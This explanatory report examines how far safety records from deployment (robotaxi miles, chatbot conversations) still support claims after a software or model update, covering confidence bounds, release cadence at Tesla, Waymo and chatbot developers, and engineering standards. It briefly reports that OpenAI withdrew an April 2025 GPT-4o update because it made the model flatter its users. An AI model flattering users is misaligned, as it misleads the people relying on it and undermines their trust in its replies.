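# How far safety evidence from deployment still counts after a software or model update

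## What is deployment evidence, and why does an update put it in doubt?

Deployment evidence is what real use has shown about a system's safety, such as crashes per mile driven or harmful replies per conversation. Test results, by contrast, come from before release, when a developer tries the system in simulators, on closed tracks or with prepared questions. Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no human at the wheel) or chatbots often cite deployment evidence, but they also keep changing their systems. A version is one fixed state of the deployed system, including its software, its instructions, its model weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) and, for a vehicle, its hardware. An update replaces one version with another. The miles or conversations in the record then come from the old version, but passengers, users and regulators want to know how safe the new one is.

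Deployment records have become very large. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, counts 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles with no human driver in the car, through June 2026. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of them and the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, with the rest in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reported that the company had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October. "Autonomous" can be a looser term than "rider-only", so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

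Chatbot developers usually report how many people use their products. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A weekly user may ask one question or hold fifty long conversations, so these figures indicate scale but don't measure how much use took place.

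### From a record to a rate

Exposure is the amount of use a record covers, measured in miles, trips, conversations or users. An event rate is the number of events, such as crashes, deaths or harmful replies, divided by the exposure. For example, 30 crashes in 10 million miles is a rate of 3 crashes per million miles.

That is the observed rate, which depends partly on chance. The same fleet, driving the same streets for another 10 million miles, might have 24 crashes or 37. The underlying rate is what matters for the future, but nobody observes it directly. A confidence bound is the ceiling that the data support for that rate at a stated level of confidence, commonly 95%.

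How tight the ceiling can be depends on the exposure. Waymo illustrates this with a school district in which 300 of 1,000 students fail an exam. If 10 students fail in a class of 20, the rate is well above the district's, but the class is too small for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If only one student in the class fails, the difference is significant. Small samples can reveal large differences but miss moderate ones, which matters when someone splits a long record into short pieces, one for each version.

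For the gravest events, the count so far is often zero, and then the bound takes a simple form. Let F be the probability of an event in any one mile. The probability of getting through a mile without one is 1 − F, and if every mile carries the same risk, independently of the others, the probability of getting through n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose a fleet has in fact driven n miles without an event. A high value of F would make such a run very unlikely. The 95% bound is the value of F at which the chance of the run drops to 5%:

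(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is very nearly −F. So nF ≈ 3, and

F ≈ 3/n

If a system drives n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that the event rate is at most about 3/n per mile. For a million such miles, the limit is about 3 events per million miles. The same rule works for trips or conversations.

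Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the miles driven would be at most 5%. This is not a 95% probability that the system is safe. Calculating that kind of probability also requires beliefs about the failure rate held before the driving began.

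### The 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive that many miles without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

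The required mileage depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the automotive industry sometimes uses for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles; at 99% it gives about 422 million. The requirement also rises if anyone dies. With one death in the record, the 3 in the rule becomes roughly 4.7, and the fleet needs some 435 million miles to support the same claim. These mileages only set an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

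More common events require far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a system matches that rate. The events that people care about most therefore require the longest records, which are also the most likely to span many versions. A developer can perhaps leave a system unchanged for 4 million miles, but is unlikely to do so for 275 million.

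When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's whole test fleet was 55 cars that had driven some 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now covered 271.3 million miles, more than 200 times as many. That total can't be compared directly with RAND's 275 million, which applies to miles without a death and to a national average that includes motorcycles, trucks and rural highways. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the areas it serves, and it doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it judges the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. For more common outcomes, it reports a large advantage over human drivers, including 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

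### The assumption of a constant rate

The derivation above multiplied 1 − F by itself n times, which is valid only if F was the same in every mile. Using the result as a forecast also assumes that F will stay the same in future miles. Zhao and colleagues write that a constant-rate model such as RAND's may suit an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions. But developers update their cars while the miles accumulate, so the vehicle changes.

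When several versions contribute to a record without events, the record bounds only their *average* event rate, weighted by the miles each version drove. If version 1 drove n₁ miles at rate F₁, version 2 drove n₂ miles at rate F₂, and so on, the chance of no events is close to e raised to the power −(F₁n₁ + F₂n₂ + …). Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound of about 3 on the sum in brackets. Dividing by the total mileage n gives the familiar bound of 3/n, which now applies to the average rate. That average can be very low even if the newest version has a high rate, as long as the newest version drove only a small share of the miles.

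In an invented example, a fleet drives 270 million miles under older versions and 5 million under a new one, all without a death. Pooled, the 275 million miles support a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. But if the new version were ten times as deadly as a human driver, it would cause an average of 0.55 deaths in 5 million miles, with about a 58% chance of causing none. The pooled record would therefore be more likely than not to show no deaths, despite the new version's much higher death rate. If a version has not yet driven at all, the record is compatible with any death rate for it, because none of the miles are its own.

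Miles driven before an update can also make the new version look worse than it is. Developers mostly release updates to improve the system, and Zhao and colleagues expect the machine-learned core of a driverless car to improve with experience. They also point out that if a car in testing caused a death, the developer would have to redesign it, and the redesign could make the fatality data obsolete. That data would include the death itself, the event that contributes most to the estimate.

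Zhao and colleagues accept a constant accident rate across updates only as a first approximation, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Many driverless cars have a separate, fairly simple safety subsystem that can, for instance, stop the car when something goes wrong. If that subsystem doesn't depend on machine learning and developers leave it alone, it might hold the overall accident rate steady while the rest of the software changes. But the updated software makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may catch them less well than it caught the old ones. Zhao and colleagues also mention an earlier statistical study in which crash rates per mile appeared constant over time, but they don't consider it enough to justify the assumption. That seems right, because although a steady rate through past updates is encouraging, the next update may be of another kind.

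Conditions can change as well as cars. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective actions, but that, according to the department, the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it has little bearing on freeways. The company says the recent incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not change its crash rates, and a bound on crashes does not limit how often other events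 happen, such as cars entering construction zones.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about today's technology from miles driven by an earlier version.

### Why chatbot use makes a weaker record

A chatbot with over a billion weekly users would have by far the better record if its conversations were known to be harmless, but that is hard to establish. If each user held just one conversation a week, there would be over a billion conversations in seven days. A billion conversations without harm would support a harm rate of at most 3 per billion.

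Car crashes are easier to detect than harmful replies from a chatbot. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report every crash in which an airbag deploys or anyone alleges an injury, and the car's sensors record the collision. A harmful reply often looks like any other reply. Wrong advice about a medicine may badly hurt a reader unless they check it with a pharmacist, and the developer sees the same text either way. Encouragement that would suit most people can deepen a delusion in someone who is ill. Any harm happens later and outside the conversation, and the person affected may never connect the two.

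Undetected harm weakens the bound that the rule gives. If a developer's monitoring catches a fraction d of the harmful replies, then n conversations with no *detected* harm bound dF by 3/n, and so bound F by 3/(dn). If monitoring catches one harmful reply in a thousand, the billion conversations support an upper bound of 3 per million, a thousand times higher than before. If nobody knows d, they support no particular bound. An update makes this problem worse because the new version may go wrong in ways that the old monitoring was not built to detect. A fall in detected harm could then mean either that the model is safer or that the monitoring is missing more.

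Crashes are under-reported too, mostly those of human drivers, but in this case researchers have measured the under-reporting. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them.

Chatbots also lack that benchmark. Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total vehicle mileage in the counties where it operates, then adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People argue over the details but agree on what kind of number they need. Nobody keeps a comparable count of how often people give harmful advice per conversation, and it isn't obvious which people to count. A doctor, a friend and a stranger on an internet forum would set very different standards, and a single chatbot is used in place of all of them. Without a human benchmark, the natural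 comparison for a new chatbot version is the previous version, and a finding that the new one is no worse is only as reassuring as the old one's record.

### In full, in part or not at all

Once an update has broken the constant-rate assumption, one can treat the old record in three ways. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles with no deaths, and its developer now installs a new version.

Counting the old miles in full leaves the bound at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is sound if the new version is no more dangerous than the versions that drove those miles, but that has to be shown. Pooling miles across versions is reasonable for describing the past, and Waymo does it for most of its published research because smaller portions of data would have less statistical power. But the company treats the safety of a new release as a separate question, which it answers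 with its own checks before release.

One can instead reset the count and give the old miles no weight. After the new version's first million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. It would need the full 275 million miles without a death to regain the bound the fleet had the day before the update. If another update arrived first, the count would return to zero.

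One can also count only part of the old miles, and the share that still counts is the carry-over. With a carry-over of one half, the fleet keeps the equivalent of 137.5 million miles, and the bound rises to about 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. Most people would probably find partial counting sensible, but the arithmetic doesn't determine whether the share should be one half, nine tenths or one hundredth. A defensible share has to depend on what the update changed and how strong the grounds are for thinking it made nothing worse. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to turn those grounds into a number. It calculates the lowest confidence consistent with the few prior beliefs an assessor can defend.

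## How often do robotaxis and chatbots change, and what changes in an update?

Cruise was a robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. In 2020, VentureBeat reported that Cruise released major new firmware (the software built into its cars) as often as twice a week, up to 45 times more often than before. Its test cars in California drove 502,755 miles in the second half of 2019. Two releases a week would have meant 52 in that half-year, with fewer than 10,000 miles for each, far below the 4 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed for injuries.

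Cruise reported one disengagement (when the technology fails or the test driver has to take over) every 7,635 miles in the first half of 2019 and one every 20,110 miles in the second half. It credited upgrades and new testing procedures for the difference. A single figure for the year would have been about 12,200 miles, which is far from the rate in either half.

Waymo has published more about how it approves a release than about how often it makes one. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a development cycle that ends with a review of each candidate release, but doesn't state how long a cycle lasts. Waymo sends out an approved release in phases, across the fleet and in each city, so cars running different releases can be on the same streets on the same day, and a monthly crash count may mix them. Larger changes are easier to date because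 Waymo needs permission for them. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004 (Tier 2)* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved amendments to the terms of Waymo's driverless service on 17 March and 21 November 2025, about eight months apart.

### Tesla's version numbers

Tesla's releases are easier to follow because apps for owners record which software each car receives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives with a human watching and ready to take over, so its miles are not rider-only miles. However, Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that version 15 shares its vision encoder, the part that interprets camera images of the road, with Tesla's driverless robotaxi service.

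The table below lists dated releases of Tesla's FSD since version 14, which began to reach customers in October 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025). Most of the 2026 dates come from Tessie, an app for owners, in *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) and its pages on later builds (a build is the car's complete software package, including the driving software). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla FSD V14.3.13 rolls out with unchanged release notes* (2026) reports one more release, based on an observer's post. Schock's *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (2026) identifies the first build of version 15, which went only to recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada.

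| Date | Driving software | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | v14 | | Electrek |
| 17 May 2026 | v14.3.3 | 2026.14.6.6 | Tessie |
| 3 June 2026 | v14.3.3 | 2026.14.6.7 | Tessie |
| 15 June 2026 | v14.3.4 | 2026.14.6.11 | Tessie |
| 2 July 2026 | v14 Lite (older computer) | 2026.20.5.1 | Tessie |
| 20 October 2026 | v14.3 Lite (older computer) | 2026.38.5.10 | Tessie |
| 24 October 2026 | v14.3.13 | | 24/7 Wall St. |
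| 21 November 2026 | v15.0.1 | 2026.38.6.11 | Faisal; Schock |

Tesla's driving software changed major version once in thirteen and a half months, but its sub-version changed far more often. The nine steps from v14.3.4 to v14.3.13 took 131 days, or about two weeks each if Tesla skipped no numbers. The table is incomplete. EV Inventory's *Tesla 2025.32 Release Notes* and Tesla Info's *Tesla Software Release 2025.38* together list v14.1, v14.1.1, v14.1.4, v14.1.5, v14.1.7 and v14.2, and three more sub-versions, v14.3 to v14.3.2, had reached cars by about the end of April 2026. Roth found 93 sub-versions from v10 to v14.3 in owners' crowdsourced reports.

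Builds come out even more often. Teslascope's *Software Updates* counts 113 in 2025 and 138 in 2024, or more than two a week. Many of the changes, such as new maps of charging stations, don't affect driving. Builds also don't match driving versions one to one. Teslascope shows v14.3.2 in three builds, while build 2026.2.9 contained v14.2.2.5 for cars with Tesla's newer computer and v12.6.4 for cars with the older one. Two cars with the same build number can therefore have driving software two major versions apart.

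Readers can't always tell from release notes how much an update changed. The notes for v14.3.3 and v14.3.4 open with the same list of improvements, and v14.3.13 came with the same notes as the release before it. 24/7 Wall St. reasonably takes unchanged notes as a sign of bug fixes, but a developer could also retrain a network without changing the notes, and an owner would have no way to know.

At the other extreme, Tesla says version 15 upgrades every part of the driving network and makes critical interventions, in which the human has to step in, 25 times rarer. As Faisal points out, Tesla has not published the underlying rate or the data, so nobody outside the company knows how accurate that figure is. If it is right, version 14's record greatly understates how well version 15 drives.

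### Chatbot releases

Developers release new chatbot models every few weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, so the gap between releases shrank from fourteen weeks to four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Haiku 4.5 on 15 October and Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

Google released models faster in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the four, had topped Artificial Analysis's index three weeks earlier, when only selected users had access to it. A model can therefore have a public score and some real use before most people can try it.

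These counts only roughly match the changes any one person sees. Sonnet, Haiku and Opus are different sizes of model, so someone who used only Haiku that autumn would have seen one new model, although the release calendar lists three. Users may also see changes not included in the counts, because much of what shapes a chatbot's replies lies outside the model and can change between releases.

### The parts of a robotaxi that can change

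Favarò and colleagues define a configuration as a particular combination of hardware and software, on a specific vehicle platform, for a specific use such as ride-hailing. It covers the base vehicle, the sensors and their firmware, the computer, the way the car drives, and the operations that support the car, including remote assistance, roadside help and maintenance. Waymo assesses each configuration in a context, which includes the conditions the cars may drive in, the cities and the size of the fleet. Tripling the fleet while keeping the same software changes the context but not the configuration.

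The driving model is the most obvious thing to change, and some changes to it affect far more situations than others. A file at NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, contains Tesla's list of its changes. One made the camera check for Summon, a feature that moves a parked car without anyone at the wheel, stricter about snow and condensation on the front camera. Tesla sent it to existing cars on 20 January 2025 and built it into new ones from 9 March. Another change from the same March date installed a new occupancy network, a neural network that estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. An engineer can list the situations in which a stricter camera check matters, but a new occupancy network may produce slightly different estimates on any street, so it is much harder to say which miles in the old record it doesn't affect.

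A car may behave differently after an update even if its trained network stays the same. For FSD v14.3, Tesla rewrote the compiler, the program that translates a network into instructions for the car's chip, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. According to Tesla's release notes, the rewrite made reaction time 20% faster. Faster reactions are probably welcome, but they may also make the car brake sooner for things that turn out to be harmless.

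Changes to maps and route data can also affect how a car drives. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 draws on other Tesla drivers' routes at the start and end of a trip. If Tesla refreshes that data between releases, a car could choose a different way into a car park with the same version installed. Remote assistance can also change without new software, for instance when a company gives its staff new instructions for advising a stuck car.

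The operating area can change from one hour to the next. Waymo told its California regulator that it may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. It must also follow state orders, such as the one in November 2026 that barred its driverless cars from freeways. These restrictions don't change the cars' abilities, but they do change the mix of miles used to calculate later crash rates.

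### Waymo's new vehicle

Waymo's largest recent hardware change is the move from the Jaguar I-PACE to a second electric vehicle, the Ojai. The November 2025 permit amendment allowed Waymo to deploy the Ojai in California. In January 2026, Waymo asked the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, to approve an updated safety plan so it could carry paying passengers in the Ojai as well as the Jaguar. By then, Waymo's cars had provided more than 10 million trips in California.

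The Jaguar and the Ojai both carry what Waymo calls the Waymo Driver, and the request describes the same roads, speeds and weather for both, but their hardware differs. When Waymo presented the new generation of its system in August 2024, it listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light) and 6 radars. The generation on the Jaguar has 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars. Better sensors may well make up for the smaller number, as Waymo says, but a camera in a new position has different blind spots, and a different body has different brakes, mass and crash protection. The Jaguar's miles are therefore only indirect evidence of the Ojai's safety.

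Waymo's approval process partly accounts for this. Favarò and colleagues write that a new sensor suite or base vehicle model may prompt reviews beyond those for an ordinary release. The product name, however, stays the same. Passengers order a Waymo in either case, and a mileage total for "the Waymo Driver" can combine miles from both vehicles without distinguishing them. Waymo did rename the new vehicle from Zeekr to Ojai, but without changing its configuration.

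### What a chatbot's model name leaves out

Seven layers of a chatbot can change separately. The first is the weights, which the developer changes by training. The developer also puts a system prompt before every conversation to set the chatbot's role and limits, and can replace it without training. Safety filters are separate programs that screen questions or replies. Tools let the chatbot search the web or run code, and memory lets it use a user's earlier conversations. In products with several models, a router selects which one answers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them. The serving software runs the model on data-centre chips, much as Tesla's compiler does in the car.

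A change in any of these layers can matter for safety. A looser filter lets through replies that the old one would have blocked, even though the model's weights are the same. A router with a new threshold sends some medical questions to the fast model instead of the slow one that used to handle them. For memory, it seems more useful to count the feature as part of the version and the stored contents as part of the conditions of use, like the traffic a car meets. The contents differ for every user, so if they counted as part of the version, no two people would be talking to the same one.

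A chatbot equivalent of Waymo's configuration would therefore have to specify all seven layers and the intended use, such as general chat or customer service. A model name usually identifies only a family of weights, and sometimes the weights change while the name stays the same. For example, OpenAI's release notes record updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025. (OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because it made the model flatter its users.) Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can follow changes to that layer, but those prompts don't apply to products that other businesses build on Claude.

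Because the layers change separately, a full configuration lasts less time than any one part of it. In a hypothetical case, a developer changes the weights every eight weeks, the system prompt every four and the filters every two, making seven changes every eight weeks. If no two changes coincide, a configuration lasts eight days on average, though the model's name may change only once in those eight weeks.

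Tesla's product name has the same weakness. The company's web page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, reports seven times fewer major and minor collisions with FSD engaged, and cautions that features vary with the car's hardware, software version and region. The collision figure combines all of these variations. For cars with the older computer, Tesla made v14 Lite by distillation, training a network to imitate the one in newer cars. Even if the imitation is good, v14 Lite is a different network on a different computer, so the newer cars' miles don't test it. Names can also change while the software stays the same. The notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* list "Navigate on Autopilot" under the new name "Navigate on Autosteer" and add that the features behave as before.

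### Who can stay on an old version

Robotaxi passengers get whatever software version the car is running, and nearby pedestrians have even less choice. A Tesla owner can put off installing an update. In the spring of 2026, however, owners with the older computer had to stay on v12.6.4 because Tesla had not yet made a v14 that their cars could run.

Businesses that use a chatbot model through its developer's programming interface have more control, because they can request a dated snapshot, a set of weights that the developer promises not to change. OpenAI offered GPT-4o as the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and later as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It also offered the undated name gpt-4o, which pointed to one of the snapshots. On 2 October 2024 OpenAI moved that pointer from the May snapshot to the August one, so customers who requested gpt-4o got new weights without changing their own software. OpenAI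 had announced the move, but for customers who missed the notice it had the same effect as a silent update, one that the developer makes without telling users.

A snapshot fixes only the weights. The deployed system can still change if the developer alters its filters or serving software, or if the customer rewrites its own system prompt. Snapshots are also eventually retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail and the customer has to move to another. That notice may be enough for a small business with a simple product, but it is short for a hospital that has spent a year collecting evidence on one snapshot.

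People who use a chatbot through its app can only use the versions the developer keeps available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, brought it back for paying users within days after many complained, and removed it again on 13 February 2026. Businesses could still use it through the programming interface after that date. Only people who have downloaded a model's weights, which some developers allow, can keep a version for as long as they like, but the developer cannot fix faults in those copies.

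## Why do critics say that each version is a new system?

If a robotaxi's software changes every few weeks and some part of a chatbot changes every few days, the simplest way to treat the old record is to throw it away. Some safety engineers think this is also the only honest way. Their argument has four premises:

1. A record is evidence about the version that earned it.
2. Software fails because of faults in its design, not because it wears out.
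3. Any change can add a fault, and a small change can add a serious one.
4. In a system that learned its behaviour from data, nobody can rule out a new fault by inspecting the change.

They conclude that a new version starts from nothing, however well the previous one did.

Design faults matter here because they behave differently from wear. Brake pads wear out at a fairly steady rate, and a new pad from the same factory has about the same chance of failing as the one it replaces. A design fault sits in every copy of the software from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the car meets a situation that triggers it. If U is the set of all such situations, the failure rate is the total probability of meeting one of them:

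failure rate = sum of P(D) over all situations D in U

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, use a sum of this kind to compare an old version, A, with a new one, B. A long record without failures shows that the situations in A's set are rare. An update replaces A's set with B's. Suppose it removes some situations, R, that used to cause failures, and adds others, N, that did not:

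failure rate of B = failure rate of A − P(R) + P(N)

The developer usually knows a lot about R, because its engineers wrote the update to fix those failures. It knows much less about N. Version A handled every situation in N correctly, so A's record doesn't show which situations they are, and some of them could be common.

The size of a change is a poor guide to the size of N. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The “Small” Change Fallacy for autonomous system safety*, give the example of Mariner 1, a NASA probe to Venus whose loss in 1962 is usually blamed on one missing character. They add that the parts of a large program depend on one another, so a change to a tiny fraction of the code can affect the rest. They accept that a very rigorous analysis of a change and its effects might justify an exception, but expect such analysis to work badly where the parts are tightly connected.

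Even that exception is doubtful for a learned system. An engineer can sometimes trace which functions use an altered line of code, but retraining a network can alter all of its weights at once, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as stopping for school buses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) They require tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. For machine-learned parts, they think using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Koopman and colleagues also observe that passing a test suite rules out only the bugs that the suite can find.

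### Which changes trigger a reset?

The strictest view is that any change to the software makes a new system. Chambers (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that changing one line of code cancels any claim that software has proven itself in use. Tesla was then sending its cars version 7.1, which introduced the Summon parking feature, over the owners' home Wi-Fi. By Chambers's argument, a Tesla that updates overnight is a new vehicle that "has not been driven an inch".

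Chambers (2025) later extended the rule to a changed parameter in a neural network, which would cover every retraining of a chatbot. In the same message, Chambers praised Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to work out what happens inside such networks, but described that work as still a research project. The argument arguably fits chatbots better than cars, because a chatbot's behavior comes mostly from its learned part. Even when a change is readable, such as a new sentence in a system prompt, reading it won't reveal how the model's replies will change across millions of conversations.

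Chambers's example of a small change with large effects was the outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 2 July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the web. Like Mariner 1, this shows that a tiny change can be disastrous, but not how often tiny changes are disastrous.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, assumes that human driving causes one death per million hours and sets a goal of making machines a thousand times safer. Showing that a car met this goal would take at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles. If someone then changed a single line of the planning software, which decides what the car does next, the testing "must start all over again", because the change might have caused a failure that was absent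 from the first 30 billion miles.

The critics' argument for resetting the evidence applies only to planning. Other road users react to what a car does, so a recording made with the old planner doesn't show how they would have reacted to the new one. Developers can test sensing on recorded data, because a camera's view of a pedestrian depends much less on the decisions the software makes afterwards. A change to the sensing software would therefore not require another 30 billion miles on the road.

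Mobileye was also promoting an alternative to mileage. Its method, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a set of mathematical rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though other cars may still hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that with a planner that follows those rules, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. They also reject simulators as an alternative to mileage, and Mobileye benefits if mileage looks hopeless. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but much of its force comes from the thousandfold target. By the paper's estimate, showing that a car matches the human death rate would take only 30 million miles, or about 90 million at the 95% confidence level. Waymo has driven three times that, although not with one version.

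Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, takes a less strict position than Chambers. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), he objects to counting field experience from before the last change that can affect safety-relevant behaviour. Under that rule, a car's earlier record would presumably still count after an update to its maps of charging stations, but not after its occupancy network was retrained. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he wrote that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience", which is a weaker claim than saying it always does.

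The argument reached a wider audience in January 2026, when *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quoted Koopman as saying that companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates, since bad software could make a car deadly from one week to the next. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, doubted that it makes sense to pool versions 1.0 to 3.0 and compare the total with human drivers. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update could explain why Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, a fault for which the company issued a recall in December 2025. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly and said that it tests and reviews every major update. Cummings's explanation is a hypothesis, but a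 long record from earlier versions could not have ruled out a new fault of this kind.

Resetting only after major updates is practical, but it fits poorly with the view that no change is small. Someone has to decide which updates are major, and a developer that decides for itself has a reason to set the threshold high. Koopman and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2019 about federal guidance that recommended a new safety assessment only after significant changes.

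Statistical bounds for driverless cars have the same limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its results to periods between significant software updates or between changes in the operating environment.

### What do engineering standards demand after a change?

Engineers who write safety standards faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. A proven-in-use argument rests on a long record of operation without dangerous failure, and it can replace some of the evidence a manufacturer would otherwise need about how it designed a part.

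IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts such arguments only under strict conditions. According to Salako and colleagues, the record must come from an identical system used under identical conditions, so the record of a slightly different version is not admissible. After a change, the manufacturer must therefore justify the new version in other ways, such as design analysis and testing, or start collecting operating hours again.

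The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a famous justification for the condition about use. The rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's navigation system on a proven-in-use argument, but the new rocket flew a different path, and a value the software calculated grew too large for the space set aside for it. The record failed to carry over because the same software was being used under different conditions. Koopman and colleagues add that the engineers had left in a function Ariane 5 didn't need, to avoid requalifying the component. The faulty calculation was part of that function. A rule that requires requalification after every change can thus discourage changes that would make a system safer.

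ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, is a little more flexible. It allows proven-in-use credit for a part whose definition and conditions of use are identical or very nearly identical to those of a part already in service. The manufacturer must keep the part under change control and analyse the safety effects of any modification, so a change puts the credit in doubt without automatically cancelling it. But for the most safety-critical functions, the standard requires a rate below one incident per billion hours at 70% confidence. A record without events would have to cover about 1.2 billion hours to show this, using the formula with 0.3 in place of 0.05. At 25 miles per hour, that is 30 billion miles, more than a hundred times Waymo's total.

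ISO 26262 also covers only functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish this from what they call nominal safety, which is whether the car makes safe decisions when everything works as designed. A network that runs without faults but misjudges a gap in traffic falls largely outside the standard, and so would much of what people hope to learn from a robotaxi's crash record.

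DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, lets an applicant seek credit for product service history, meaning the software's record in earlier use. How much credit the authorities give depends on factors including how well the applicant tracked versions and reported problems, how stable the software was, how closely the earlier use resembles the new one, and what effect any modifications had. An applicant who has changed the software can still cite its history but has to show that the history is still relevant after the changes.

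Robotaxi software would have difficulty under all three documents because they were written for parts that stay the same for years. After a change, however, IEC 61508, as Salako and colleagues read it, excludes the old version's record, while ISO 26262 and DO-178C allow an argument about what the change did.

### Does old evidence lose all its relevance?

Salako and colleagues think the strict rule is arguably "too Draconian". They grant that after a change, the old experience is no longer a sample of the process that an assessor wants to predict, but they consider it only a little less relevant. They write that small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do.

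The disagreement is about N, the situations in which only the new version fails. Supporters of a full reset stress that N could be anything. Salako and colleagues reply that it is usually small, and that an assessor should estimate the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, which they call φ, the confidence in improvement. For a version that only fixes known bugs, φ depends on how often similar fixes have made things worse in systems with similar complexity and approval procedures. How many of the old miles still count for a given φ is a separate calculation. Their introduction gives no count to support the claim that N is usually small, although their whole reply depends on it.

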